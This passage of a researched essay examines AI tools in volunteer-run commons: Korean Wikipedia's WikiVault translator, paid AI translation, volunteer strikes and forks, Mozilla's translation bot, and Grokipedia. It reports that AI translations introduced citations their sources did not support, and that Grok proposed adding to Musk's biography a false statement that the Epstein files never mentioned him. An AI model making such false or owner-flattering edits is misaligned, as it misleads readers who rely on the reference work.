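2. WikiVault tidies the English wikitext and looks for Korean counterparts to its links and templates, the reusable blocks that produce features such as fact boxes.
3. An AI model translates the text into the plain, non-honorific style that Korean Wikipedia uses. At launch this was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.
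4. The software repairs leftover faults in the links and markup.
5. The editor compares the two versions side by side, corrects the Korean and publishes it or saves it as a draft.

Some of WikiVault's design choices reflect long experience of editing. For example, it could have removed every broken template automatically, but its designer left some in place because a missing template might be worth creating.

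WikiVault can also draft a new article from sources it finds through Google, but editors rarely use this feature. From July 2025, translations made up 99.3% of the articles they created with the tool. One editor who drafted an article on *gochujang-jjigae*, a spicy stew, found that the sources were blogs and columns unsuitable for Wikipedia and had to look for new ones.

### Release before debate

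WikiVault's developers tested it with Wikimedia Korea's staff and editors at in-person meetings, but did not announce it to the wider community until people could use it. One person involved had seen just mentioning AI start long arguments on other editions, and expected an exhausting debate about AI in general. Optional tools of this kind don't need the community's approval in advance, so the developers decided to release WikiVault and withdraw it if the response was bad.

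This let editors argue about a tool they could try, but it also let a small group set the initial terms. Almost everyone who replied to the announcement in May 2025 was an administrator, according to grapesurgeon, and most simply thanked the developer. The tool drew little reaction abroad. The education writer Stephen Downes, who had not been able to try WikiVault, wrote in a short blog post that he found the case for it convincing (Downes, 2025).

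The developers built in three safeguards. WikiVault is off by default, and registered users must switch it on in their preferences. It tags each edit made with it, so that others can find them. Users also see a notice that they must review the translation because they are responsible for the result.

One interviewee said the opt-in step was meant to stop people from creating many articles quickly and leaving others to clean them up. The step also favoured well-connected editors, since those who worked quietly on individual articles might never hear of the tool. One newcomer learned of it only because a mentor recommended it. He said that without the tool, he might have given up on Wikipedia while trying to learn its markup.

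### What 55 editors produced

Song and colleagues interviewed ten of WikiVault's 55 users and analysed Korean Wikipedia's public records from July 2024 to February 23, 2026. The study is not fully independent, because Wikipedia's WikiVault page names the paper's second author, Ted Yoo, as the tool's developer. But the figures below come from public data that other researchers can check.

| May 2025 to February 2026 | All of Korean Wikipedia | With WikiVault | WikiVault's share |
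|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Text added, in bytes | 813.7 million | 220.0 million | 27.0% |

The average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes, compared with about 400 for other edits. Bytes include footnotes and markup, much of which a translation carries over from the English article, so WikiVault's share of new prose may differ from 27%. Nearly 80% of WikiVault's users had made more than 1,000 edits before first trying it.

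The team also reports that pages edited with WikiVault received 36.6% of all page views. That figure is doubtful because it is based on a total of only 8.8 million views. The team's data covers a million articles, so each would have averaged fewer than nine views in almost ten months.

The team also examined what happened to the articles afterwards. For existing articles, they used difference-in-differences, matching 1,767 articles that received a WikiVault edit with 1,767 that never did. The paired articles were similar in age, subject, length, readership and recent editing, and the team compared them for four weeks before and after the edit. Articles created with WikiVault have no earlier history, so the team could match 4,360 of them to other articles only by week of creation and broad subject. This comparison is weaker because WikiVault's users are unusually experienced, and their articles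 might have been longer even without the tool.

New WikiVault articles were 68% longer than matched articles at creation and still 65% longer after twelve weeks. They had about 30% more readers in the first two weeks, but this advantage did not last. In the eleventh and twelfth weeks they had about half as many readers as the matched articles, although these estimates are imprecise.

Editors were 13.6 percentage points more likely to remove something from a new WikiVault article in the week it was created than from a matched article. After that, they rarely changed the text. This could mean that the translations were good or that few people had checked them.

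In the week after a WikiVault edit, existing articles were 8.2 percentage points more likely than matched articles to receive another edit. The difference fell to 3.1 points in the second week and 1.9 in the third, and was no longer statistically significant in the fourth. These figures include further edits by the person who used WikiVault, so they don't show that the new text attracted other volunteers.

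Four weeks after the edit, the existing articles had twice as many views as expected from the comparison, with a plausible range from 6% more to almost four times as many. Editors may also have chosen subjects that were about to attract attention, such as a forthcoming film, which would raise the estimate even if the translation had no effect.

The same articles were 9.1 times as long as expected in the week of the edit, 4.4 times as long a week later, and 2.6 times as long after four weeks. Editors removed text from only a small share of the articles in those weeks, so later cuts can hardly explain such a steep drop. The first figure probably overstates how much the articles grew.

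### The review backlog

Some users checked WikiVault's output closely, including one who compared it with both the English original and Google Translate's version. Another user usually published the translation immediately and put it on a personal list to review later. A third thought the output read so much like their own translations that it needed little review.

Korean Wikipedia already had ways of dealing with poor translations, including a guide to unnatural phrasing, a category for unreviewed translations and group events to repair them. These had worked while the number of poor translations was manageable. One administrator told Song and colleagues that 3,366 articles remained in the unreviewed category.

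WikiVault's users published an average of about 180 new articles a week. If all 3,366 unreviewed translations were new WikiVault articles and the count dates from the end of the study, the community had reviewed only about 100 of them a week. The true rate is uncertain because the count may include other translations.

Editors created a category for unreviewed WikiVault articles and formed a team to review them. When that wasn't enough, a supporter of the tool proposed limiting how many translations each user could make in a day, partly for fear that someone would otherwise propose banning AI altogether. The proposal also let administrators restrict anyone who abused WikiVault. The developers could have imposed a limit themselves, but the community debated it on the Village Pump first. The limit took effect on February 23, 2026.

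The study's data end that day, so they don't show whether the limit reduced the backlog. A limit slows new translations but doesn't get the old ones reviewed. It may also lead editors who reach it to paste the next article into an ordinary chatbot, and WikiVault will not tag the result.

### English Wikipedia's editorial choices

A translated article keeps its original authors' decisions about what to include and whose viewpoint to present, as well as their assumptions about what readers already know. WikiVault accepts only English Wikipedia articles as sources, so these decisions and assumptions come from English Wikipedia's editors.

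One Korean administrator thought that calling an athlete "one of the world's best" broke Korean Wikipedia's neutrality policy even when a source supported the claim. The administrator also corrected Central Asian names that English Wikipedia had taken from Russian spellings instead of Uzbek or other local ones. Another editor added background that writers of English articles assume their readers have. A third considered the English article on Malaysia well written but doubted that it reflected how Malaysians see their country or covered what Korean readers need to know.

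Users can fix these problems if they notice them, but they have practical reasons to trust the English text. An article may have more than a hundred references, and some cite books that are hard to find in Korea. One editor said that using WikiVault means assuming that English Wikipedia's sources are sound. The administrator who objected to the athlete's description had also begun to meet editors who treated English Wikipedia's layouts and style as correct.

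Some editors responded by doing more work that WikiVault could not do. One travelled to Gongju and Buyeo, two historic Korean cities, to gather photographs and local material. After people on the Village Pump worried that the edition was becoming a copy of English Wikipedia, the community organised an event to write local content. An administrator noticed that reviewers increasingly expected a "Featured Article", the edition's highest grade, to offer something found only in Korean Wikipedia.

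The amount of text added each week to articles with no English counterpart stayed fairly stable after WikiVault's release. This is reassuring, but too few people used the tool to show what would happen if most editors did. Translation from other languages remained laborious, and one editor who often translates from Japanese Wikipedia still had to do much of it line by line.

### Accuracy and paid translators

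Song and colleagues did not measure how accurate the translations were. The closest evidence comes from the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reported in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that 80 translators had published 10,000 articles in three years, about half of them in the Spanish and Portuguese editions.

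In late 2025 OKA examined 119 translations across ten language pairs, with support from the Swiss Wikimedia association. Translators had changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original articles. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning. Zimmermann concluded that nobody should publish such text unreviewed.

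English Wikipedia editors found errors that OKA's translators had missed or introduced. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, a draft about the La Bourdonnayes, a French noble family, cited a book page that did not mention them, and an article on the 1879 French Senate election had paragraphs based on unrelated sources. Lebleu, of English Wikipedia's AI cleanup project, found several such errors when spot-checking the first few translations on a list.

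Zimmermann replied that editors had flagged well under 1% of OKA's articles for problems of this kind. But that figure is a poor measure of accuracy because editors may not have checked most of the others. Zimmermann also observed that the most serious case went beyond translation, because the translator had added material not in the original.

OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas, to avoid rewarding haste. But in one job advertisement, it offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their length. A translator working 40 hours a week would have two to eight hours per article. The 119 translations in OKA's own evaluation took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each.

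English Wikipedia's editors did not ban OKA, and the edition's later ban on AI-written text has an exception for translation. They ruled that an OKA translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for text that its sources do not support will be blocked after another case. Editors may then delete that person's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. Unlike Korean Wikipedia's daily limit on output, this rule holds translators responsible for accuracy, but it works only if other editors check enough articles to find the errors.

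### Editions too small to check translations

Some small editions have hardly anyone who can do that. Volunteers working in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, contained machine-translated passages.

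The "doom spiral" in the headline is a feedback loop. Wikipedia may supply much of the online text in a small language, and companies train translation systems on that text. If people fill that language's edition with faulty translations, later systems can learn the mistakes, and people may then use those systems to write more articles.

Machine translation went badly on Greenlandic Wikipedia. About 60,000 people speak the language, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the decision to close the edition. Non-speakers had used machine translation to write much of the content, according to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, and it included grammatical errors and meaningless words. The Wikimedia language committee accepted the proposal to close the edition partly because such nonsense could misrepresent the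 language. Machine translation did not cause the shortage of Greenlandic editors, but it let outsiders fill the encyclopedia with text that almost nobody could correct.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (August 2026), a comparison of language editions, found more automation in some smaller editions, though its sample was limited. In Swahili, 44 of the 106 articles examined came from the Foundation's translation tool or mainly from bots, compared with 7% or less in most European editions. The study also measured how differently the editions presented the same subjects. Excluding the automated articles barely changed the average difference on religion, so they do not seem to have made these editions much more alike. The study did not check whether the articles were correct.

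Research offers these communities little guidance. In *Machines in the Margins* (2025), Neal Reeves and Elena Simperl reviewed studies of automated writing for Wikipedia and found that most used only English articles. They thought the methods were unlikely to work in other languages without substantial changes.

### Could other communities copy WikiVault?

Song and colleagues credit "legitimacy, limitations, and legibility" with enabling Korean Wikipedia to learn from the experiment. The tool had legitimacy because a community member built it for work that other editors wanted help with. Limits on access kept a sudden influx of users from overwhelming the other editors. Tags made the tool's use legible, so editors could see what people had produced with it and debate specific articles.

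This explanation fits the events, but one case can't show which of the three conditions mattered or whether they would be enough elsewhere. The initial limits were not enough, since a few dozen experienced users still created a backlog. The tags seem the most useful, because they let reviewers track the new articles and provided evidence for the debate over a daily limit. A community that already has reviewers could easily add tags to any approved tool, but they would have done little for Greenlandic Wikipedia, which had almost no reviewers.

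Legitimacy is harder to judge. OKA faced suspicion, but this could have been because it came from outside the editions it worked on, because it paid its translators, or because it published serious errors. We can learn little from the Korean interviews about people who rejected WikiVault, because all ten participants had used it.

Song and colleagues also identify a possible paradox. WikiVault works well for people who know Korean Wikipedia's standards, but they learned those standards by doing the kind of work that the tool now does. If most people contributed through WikiVault, fewer might learn the standards.

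The risk is real, but newcomers who use the tool can still learn. They have to check sources, adapt the text for Korean readers and answer other editors' objections, which may teach them more about the community's standards than repairing markup does. They learn little if they publish the translation and leave the checking to someone else. The researchers had planned to study whether new users who started with WikiVault were more likely to keep editing, but changed course after finding that too few newcomers were using it.

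## How volunteers can block decisions, and how AI weakens that power

Volunteers rarely have a legal right to stop an operator, but operators have often backed down when volunteers protested or stopped working. In 2023 a nine-week moderators' strike made Stack Overflow change its policy on AI-written posts. In 2025 Wikipedia's editors halted a trial of AI-written summaries after about a day of complaints. Operators give way because they need the volunteers' work, goodwill and presence, and they will need volunteers less if AI can do more of the work. As far as the public record shows, no operator has yet defeated a revolt by using AI to replace the people who walked out, though Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has come closest.

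### Where the power comes from

A community veto is volunteers' practical power to stop an operator's decision by protesting, refusing to work or leaving, which can work even when they have no formal authority. In January 2016, Wikipedia's editors held a vote of no confidence in Arnnon Geshuri, whom the Wikimedia Foundation's board had just unanimously appointed as a trustee. The editors' vote did not bind the board (Groden 2016, *Fortune*), but Geshuri stepped down later that month.

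Paid staff sometimes have stronger rights than volunteer editors, who have no right to block new internal software. At Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that supports the projects, an elected works council can block such software if it isn't covered by an agreement with staff, according to Shushugah (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation staff develop union and Wikimedia user community reacts*.

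The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave it (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Loyal members try voice for longer, and managers listen more carefully if they believe that exit could follow. Hirschman placed strikes on the border between the two, since strikers stop contributing but mean to come back. Volunteers in a commons have four main levers:

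- Protest, such as open letters, votes and complaints, which costs volunteers little.
- Withdrawal of labour, when they stop writing, reviewing or moderating.
- Forking, when they take a copy of the content and continue elsewhere.
- Control of site rules and tools, because volunteers run many of the bots, filters and settings that a site depends on.

They have used these levers with mixed results:

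| Dispute | What volunteers wanted | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish Wikipedia, 2002 | No advertising, and more independence | The fork led for about two years | Wikipedia stayed free of advertising and the fork faded |
| Stack Exchange strike, 2023 | Power to remove AI content, open data, consultation | Nine weeks | The company conceded much of this |
| Reddit blackout, 2023 | Cheaper access for outside apps | Two days for many communities, weeks for some | The new prices took effect, with a few exemptions |
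| Stack Overflow's OpenAI deal, 2024 | Credit, consent and a share of the benefits | No organised end | The deal went ahead |
| Wikipedia's AI summaries, 2025 | An end to the trial | About a day | The Foundation paused it |
| Wikimedia's Community Tech team, 2026 | The team's return | A pledge to strike if asked | Partial concessions |

### Protest

The Wikimedia Foundation knew from research that many readers want a quick overview before they decide whether to read an article. In June 2025 it proposed to test Simple Article Summaries, short AI-written texts at the top of complex articles. Only mobile users who opted in would see the summaries, which would be labeled as machine-written and unverified. Editors called the experiment a "ghastly idea" and warned that it would immediately and permanently damage Wikipedia's credibility, and the Foundation paused it.

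The Foundation lost only a small optional experiment by pausing, and it kept the goodwill it needed for other projects. Stack Overflow had more to lose in May 2024, when it announced that OpenAI would pay for access to its content. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the announcement scored −1,065 (upvotes minus downvotes) on the network's policy forum. An earlier announcement of a partnership with Google had scored −459. Only users with at least 125 reputation points can downvote, so the downvotes did not come from newcomers.

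Some contributors went further and sabotaged their own posts. They deleted text, replaced it with gibberish or changed their usernames to announce that they no longer fed AI. Scholtz and colleagues found that moderator rollbacks spiked at about the same time, which suggests that moderators were restoring the posts. The company kept its deal, and in July 2025 it was still presenting OpenAI as a partner.

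Sabotage gave the contributors little power because they had already licensed their answers for anyone to reuse, and the site kept every earlier version. Volunteers can still refuse to write new answers. The protest also set volunteers against one another, since moderators had to repair what other contributors had damaged.

### Withdrawal of labour

The 2023 strike did more because it stopped work the company needed every day. On May 29 the company privately told moderators across the Stack Exchange network to stop acting on suspected AI content. The policy it published the next day differed from these instructions, according to Wu and colleagues, who analysed 2,070 messages about the dispute and interviewed 14 people involved in the network. The company had also stopped publishing its data dump, a downloadable copy of the network's posts.

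The company defended its policy by saying that moderators were suspending innocent people. Its vice-president of community told IT Brew (2023) that AI detectors had an "alarmingly high rate of false positives" and that suspensions of users with little or no history had risen sharply. Moderators replied that they relied mainly on their own judgement. The company's worry was reasonable, but it changed the rule without consulting the moderators who had to enforce it.

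Moderators planned the strike on a private Discord server, then published an open letter on June 5 and asked ordinary users to join. The company said only 22% of moderators were taking part. Mithical, a moderator, told IT Brew that the 127 strikers included most or all of the network's most active moderation teams. Both statements can be true, but the strikers' level of activity mattered more than their share of all moderators. On Stack Overflow, 15 of the 24 moderators were on strike, according to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* (2023). One moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could survive five days without moderators, but Stack Overflow's queues would fill immediately. After about four weeks, even the network's mathematics site had more than 500 unanswered requests for a moderator.

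The two sides reached an agreement on August 2, and the organisers called off the strike on August 7. The company agreed to let moderators remove AI content again, DevClass reported. It also promised to keep the data dump free, to give moderators time to comment before imposing any binding network-wide policy, and to stop requiring them to enforce private rules against users. Moderators could comment on such policies but not block them. The agreement covered moderation policy, not business contracts, so it did not help contributors who opposed the OpenAI deal nine months later.

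AI was the immediate cause of the strike, but many strikers had lost trust in the company in 2019, when it removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning or a clear explanation. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that in 2015 the same dispute over AI would not have led to a strike. Operators that have treated their volunteers better may therefore be able to impose an unpopular AI policy without provoking a strike.

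The threat of a strike has been less effective at Wikimedia. On May 20, 2026, the Foundation disbanded Community Tech, a six-person team that built tools editors had asked for. According to *Community Tech team is disbanded, controversy erupts* (Mitchsavl, Datta and HaeB, 2026), the Foundation's leaders had made the decision eight months earlier and had not consulted editors. Some editors suspected that the Foundation was attacking its staff's new union, which it denied. More than 1,000 people signed a pledge to take collective action, including a strike by editors, if the union asked. KQED later put the number at 1,190, equal to about 3% of English Wikipedia's active editors.

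By June 21, the signatories included 55 of the site's 817 administrators, or 7%. So few people delete pages and block vandals that a strike by these administrators could still slow that work. The Foundation restored the annual schedule for editors' requests and found other jobs for three of the six employees, but it did not bring back the team. Some editors were still openly considering a strike at the Wikimania conference in July, according to The Wikipedian's *Paris Syndrome* (2026). The day after the conference, the Foundation declined to recognise the union without an election. Staff voted for the union on September 3, according to Maxwell's *Over 200 Employees at SF-Based Wikimedia Foundation Vote to Unionize* (2026), which does not mention a strike by editors.

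The pledge may have helped win the smaller concessions, but the Foundation could see that most administrators had not signed. The signatories had left it to the union to call a strike, so the Foundation did not know whether or when one would happen.

### Forks

In February 2002, when the company Bomis still ran Wikipedia, its employee Larry Sanger mentioned that the site might one day carry advertising. A group of Spanish editors led by Edgar Enyedy objected, copied the Spanish articles to a server at the University of Seville, and founded the Enciclopedia Libre Universal en Español. The fork attracted most of the active editors and stayed ahead of Spanish Wikipedia until 2004.

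Wikipedia moved from a .com to a .org address later in 2002, and the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation took over in 2003. The site has never run commercial advertising. Enyedy credits the fork with much of this, but other editors opposed advertising too, so the fork's separate effect is hard to judge. The fork probably worked as well as it did because Spanish Wikipedia was less than a year old. There was little to copy, few readers were in the habit of visiting, and a small group made up most of the community.

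Leaving Stack Exchange has been much harder. After the 2019 dispute, some contributors started Codidact, a nonprofit question-and-answer site that gives users a larger role in decisions. More moved there during the 2023 strike. But Wu and colleagues found that Codidact's volunteers struggled to coordinate across time zones, that its interface looked dated, and that it had too few people to import the old posts on a large scale. Many contributors stayed where the other experts were, and one person who left said that communities fragment rather than migrate.

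Even if few people join a fork, it can strengthen the position of those who stay by making the threat of a larger exit more believable. For the same reason, some Stack Exchange users keep copies of the data dump on their own computers and share them directly with one another. With these copies, users could still start a rival site even if the company tried to prevent it.

### Control of rules and tools

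Volunteers with administrator rights can also resist a decision by editing the site's code. In 2014 administrators on German Wikipedia did this to switch off Media Viewer, a new way of displaying images that the Wikimedia Foundation wanted readers to have. The Foundation responded with Superprotect, a setting that let only its staff edit the page containing that code. It lost much of the community's trust and removed Superprotect the following year. Mitchsavl and colleagues describe the yearly survey of editors' technical wishes, which began in 2015, as a gesture of reconciliation after such disputes.

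During the Stack Exchange strike, volunteers switched off SmokeDetector, a program they had built to catch spam. *Wikipedia Workers in the UK Move to Unionise Amid Feud Over Sackings* (Sheera, 2026) reports that one signatory of the 2026 Wikipedia pledge urged others to stop their bots too and "let the vandals in if that's what it takes". Switching off bots has a quick effect because they already do so much of the routine work. It also harms readers, so people who care about the encyclopedia find it hard to do.

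Reddit's moderators can close the discussion groups they run. In July 2015 they shut many of the most popular ones for about half a day. Management responded within hours and promised the better tools and communication the moderators wanted, according to Social Media Collective's *What Just Happened on Reddit?* (2015).

The same tactic failed in June 2023. Reddit had announced that it would charge for access to its data, which would put popular outside apps such as Apollo out of business. On June 12, moderators closed more than 8,000 groups. Most planned to reopen them after 48 hours, and Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told employees that the protest would pass. When some groups stayed closed, the company warned their moderators that it could replace them. The charges took effect on July 1, with exemptions for some accessibility apps and moderation tools, and Apollo shut down.

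The moderators had announced when their protest would end, so Reddit could wait. Meeting their demands would also have cost the company more than in 2015, because it wanted to charge AI developers and other businesses for its data. And Reddit didn't need AI to replace uncooperative moderators, because other users were willing to take over.

### A bargaining calculation

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how AI could change such a dispute. Suppose that an operator would gain G from a policy that volunteers oppose. A walkout would destroy volunteer work worth V to the operator, and the operator expects it to hold with probability p. AI can replace a share r of the lost work at a cost of c. The operator drops the policy if its expected loss is greater than its gain:

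p × ((1 − r) × V + c) > G

Suppose G is 30, V is 100 and p is 0.5. Without AI, r and c are zero, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than 30, and the threat works. If AI can replace 60% of the work at a cost of 5, the expected loss falls to 0.5 × (40 + 5) = 22.5, and the operator goes ahead. At the same cost, the threat stops working once AI can replace more than 45% of the work, so AI doesn't have to match the volunteers to weaken their power.

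| Change to the example | Expected loss | Does the threat work (G = 30)? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI replacement | 50 | Yes |
| AI replaces 60% at a cost of 5 | 22.5 | No |
| The same, but the walkout is more likely to hold (p = 0.7) | 31.5 | Yes |
| The same as the second row, but the walkout also costs 20 in lost readers and donations | 32.5 | Yes |
| No AI replacement, but the work is worth only half as much (V = 50) | 25 | No |

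The last row matters for Stack Overflow. When its moderators went on strike in 2023, new posts were still arriving fast enough for unreviewed ones to pile up quickly. The site now gets so few questions that a strike would leave far less work undone, even if AI could do none of it. AI has probably weakened the remaining volunteers' power to block decisions by drawing away the people who asked questions.

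AI could also change p. Volunteers who expect a machine to take over may decide that a strike is pointless. But a small core of volunteers may agree on a strike more easily than a large, scattered community would. An operator has to guess all the quantities that the formula treats as known, and it may give in to the volunteers rather than test its guesses. The operator may also underestimate the volunteers' anger, as the Foundation seems to have done in 2026.

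### Mozilla's translation bot

Volunteers have long translated the help articles on Mozilla's support site. On October 22, 2025, Mozilla introduced a bot that machine-translated English articles into Japanese, and it overwrote more than 300 articles. On November 4, marsf, who led the Japanese team and had contributed for more than 20 years, announced the end of the community. According to Linuxiac's *AI Controversy Forces End of Mozilla's Japanese SUMO Community*, marsf complained that the bot ignored the team's translation guidelines and erased work the team had approved. It also published updates after 72 hours, which left too little time to train new volunteers on them.

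Translators in other languages raised similar objections in the forum thread for Mozilla's *Community call* (2025). The only active Italian translator thought the bot's new articles were quite accurate but said it made needless changes to existing ones, such as deleting a link he had added to explain a technical term. Two new translators he had trained lost interest because the bot translated each article within seconds of its release. Several people asked Mozilla to let active teams turn the bot off. After watching a recording of the call, one volunteer wrote that there was no opt-out.

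Mozilla's staff promised to listen, and the review period had grown to seven days. Under the revised rules in Mozilla's *How does Machine Translation work on SUMO?*, volunteers can approve, edit or reject a translation during that period. If nobody acts, it goes live labeled as AI-translated. Translations of archived articles go live immediately.

Before this arrangement, an article stayed untranslated if volunteers did nothing. Now the translation appears anyway, so volunteers have to work to stop a bad one, and a walkout lets every translation through. Mozilla loses their corrections in a walkout, but readers who can't see what is missing may not notice.

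Mozilla's bot caused the walkout, however, so this is not an example of an operator using AI to break a strike. The public discussion does not show whether the bot kept running in Japanese or whether the team ever returned. Mozilla did give AI the volunteers' work over their objections, and it kept using the bot in other languages after one team had left. Help articles are also an easy case for AI, since Mozilla writes the English originals and the volunteers mainly translate them. An operator that tried this with encyclopedia articles or disputes between users would have to replace much more of the volunteers' work.

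### *Gradual Disempowerment*

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy, pay taxes and enforce the law. A government that got its revenue and labour from AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some governments funded by oil can neglect theirs. This could happen without any AI seizing power, because each organisation has its own reasons to use cheaper and more capable machines. People would lose influence gradually, possibly for good.

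Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued on the forum LessWrong that this outcome is implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then use their own AI systems to spot the danger and defend their interests. In 2021, the researcher Paul Christiano made a related objection to an earlier version of the argument by Andrew Critch.

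The objection is strongest for people who keep some formal power. Shareholders who no longer work can still instruct a company, and citizens can still vote. Wikipedia's editors own no part of the Foundation, and their votes on board seats are only advisory. An AI assistant could therefore help them argue their case but could not make the board obey. That makes volunteers more exposed than citizens to the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But volunteers can copy the encyclopedia and leave, which citizens can't do with a country.

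### Limits on replacing volunteers

AI may make it easier for volunteers to leave and start a fork. Codidact's volunteers lacked time to build their software, and one told Wu and colleagues that work commitments had kept them from finishing a programming task. Coding agents can now do much of this programming. Song and colleagues' findings on Korean Wikipedia suggest that AI could also let a few dozen people keep a fork growing, although the fork would face the same shortage of reviewers. Attracting people is harder, because a fork starts without the original's name, search ranking or readers, and AI can't supply the other experts whom contributors want to meet. If more people get their answers from chatbots, and AI companies choose to use a fork as a source, the fork may need fewer visitors of its own.

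The open licence lets volunteers take all past work to a fork, but the operator keeps it all too, so a walkout threatens only future work. That threat is serious for an encyclopedia that has to cover elections and deaths as they happen, but much weaker for an archive of old programming answers.

Some volunteer work is also harder to hand over to AI than translation. A model may sort spam well, but moderators also settle disputes, and people accept their decisions partly because the community elected them. An operator that gave this job to its own AI would have to persuade users that the system was fair while openly in conflict with the moderators they elected. Volunteers may also own the automation themselves, as SmokeDetector's developers did, which lets them switch it off. If the operator controls the tools instead, it can more easily continue without the volunteers.

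Finally, a public revolt can threaten an operator's income as well as deprive it of labor. The Wikimedia Foundation asks readers for donations to support an encyclopedia that volunteers write, which would be awkward while those volunteers were on strike against it. A commercial site can lose advertisers, as Reddit risked when its moderators closed popular groups. These risks remain even if AI can do the volunteers' work, but they depend on people noticing the revolt. As readers move to chatbots, fewer of them will see a protest banner on the site, and the companies that buy the site's data may not mind who maintains the articles as long as the data stays reliable.

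## Whether models can maintain a commons

AI models can find many mistakes that volunteers missed, so they might be able to keep a commons accurate with far fewer people. The largest attempt so far is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a model writes and edits. It corrected nothing for five months in 2026, and studies have found its articles less neutral than Wikipedia's and more reliant on weak sources. Models do better at flagging possible errors for someone else to check, which is how Wikipedia has used software for years.

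### How Wikipedia corrects errors

Suppose someone changes a politician's year of birth from 1961 to 1916. Wikipedia publishes the edit at once and keeps the old version in the article's public history. An anti-vandalism bot may undo the change within seconds. If it doesn't, a volunteer who is checking recent edits or has the article on a personal watchlist may notice. Anyone can revert the edit, which restores the earlier version. If the person who made the change disagrees with the person who reverted it, they can argue on the article's talk page, and a third person can check the year in the cited source.

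Volunteers need software to catch bad edits quickly. In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG, one of English Wikipedia's busiest anti-vandalism bots, went offline four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated these outages as natural experiments. Reverting an edit took almost twice as long without the bot. Editors and other tools reverted a smaller share of edits at first but later caught up.

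People could therefore do the bot's job, only more slowly, but the breakdowns don't show whether the bot could replace them. According to reframetech, ClueBot NG looks for obvious vandalism, which it learns to recognize from edits that human editors have accepted or rejected. If the editors left, the bot would have no new examples to learn from when vandals changed their methods.

Later tools gave editors more control. A Wikimedia service called ORES scored edits and articles for quality, and its designers let editors inspect and dispute the scores and use them in their own tools. Song and colleagues point out that such automation usually shifts work rather than eliminating it, because volunteers still have to judge what the software flags.

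### How Grokipedia works

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025. Musk regards Wikipedia as biased to the left and presented the new site as a more neutral alternative. It is a model-maintained commons, meaning a public reference work or archive in which AI models do most of the writing, updating or checking. It opened with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026.

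xAI's model, Grok, did not start from nothing. Musk said that programmers had told it to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", according to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. Wikipedia's licence allows this.

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions. In the first few months, the typical suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

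Grok soon became the main source of suggestions too, making more than three-quarters of them by early 2026, according to an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. These rates suggest that Grok did not automatically approve its own suggestions, but they don't show whether its decisions were right. Files on Jeffrey Epstein released on January 30 mentioned Musk several times. The next day, Grok proposed adding to Musk's biography that the files had never mentioned him.

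The people who suggest changes are also a small group. In the sample that DiResta and Robertson examined, 13 users made 42.6% of all human suggestions, nearly 40,000 in total, and more than half of contributors made only one. Grokipedia now has something like a group of core contributors, but they cannot approve anything.

They may also be interested in different subjects than Wikipedia's editors are. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) scored pages according to which editors worked on them and found that the two sites' scores were only weakly correlated (0.18). The data came from shortly after Grokipedia began taking suggestions, so the difference may have changed since.

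### Five months without corrections

On April 24, 2026, Grok approved 12 changes to Grokipedia's article on ChatGPT, then stopped making decisions. DiResta and Robertson examined about 225,000 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found none accepted or rejected in the three months after April 24. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public on June 12.

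The researchers also checked whether Grok was still changing articles without recording it. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the text. Factual updates made up 97% of suggestions, and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those, so bad submissions do not explain the halt. xAI gave no public explanation.

Grokipedia's records had become unreliable before the halt. Each suggestion was attached to a specific passage, and a mass rewrite on March 14 removed many of those passages. Many accepted suggestions then appeared in the log as rejected, even where the new article still contained the change. For example, the log lists nine of ten early corrections to the biography of the actress Prunella Scales as rejected, although the article appears to include them.

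Updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on September 30 that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing users' suggestions again.

Grok had been handling suggestions within minutes before the halt, so a lack of ability was probably not the cause. Grokipedia was vulnerable because it depended entirely on one system run by one company. When Grok stopped, even the site's most dedicated users could only add to the queue, whereas Wikipedia's editors took over ClueBot NG's work when that bot broke down.

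### Accuracy and sources

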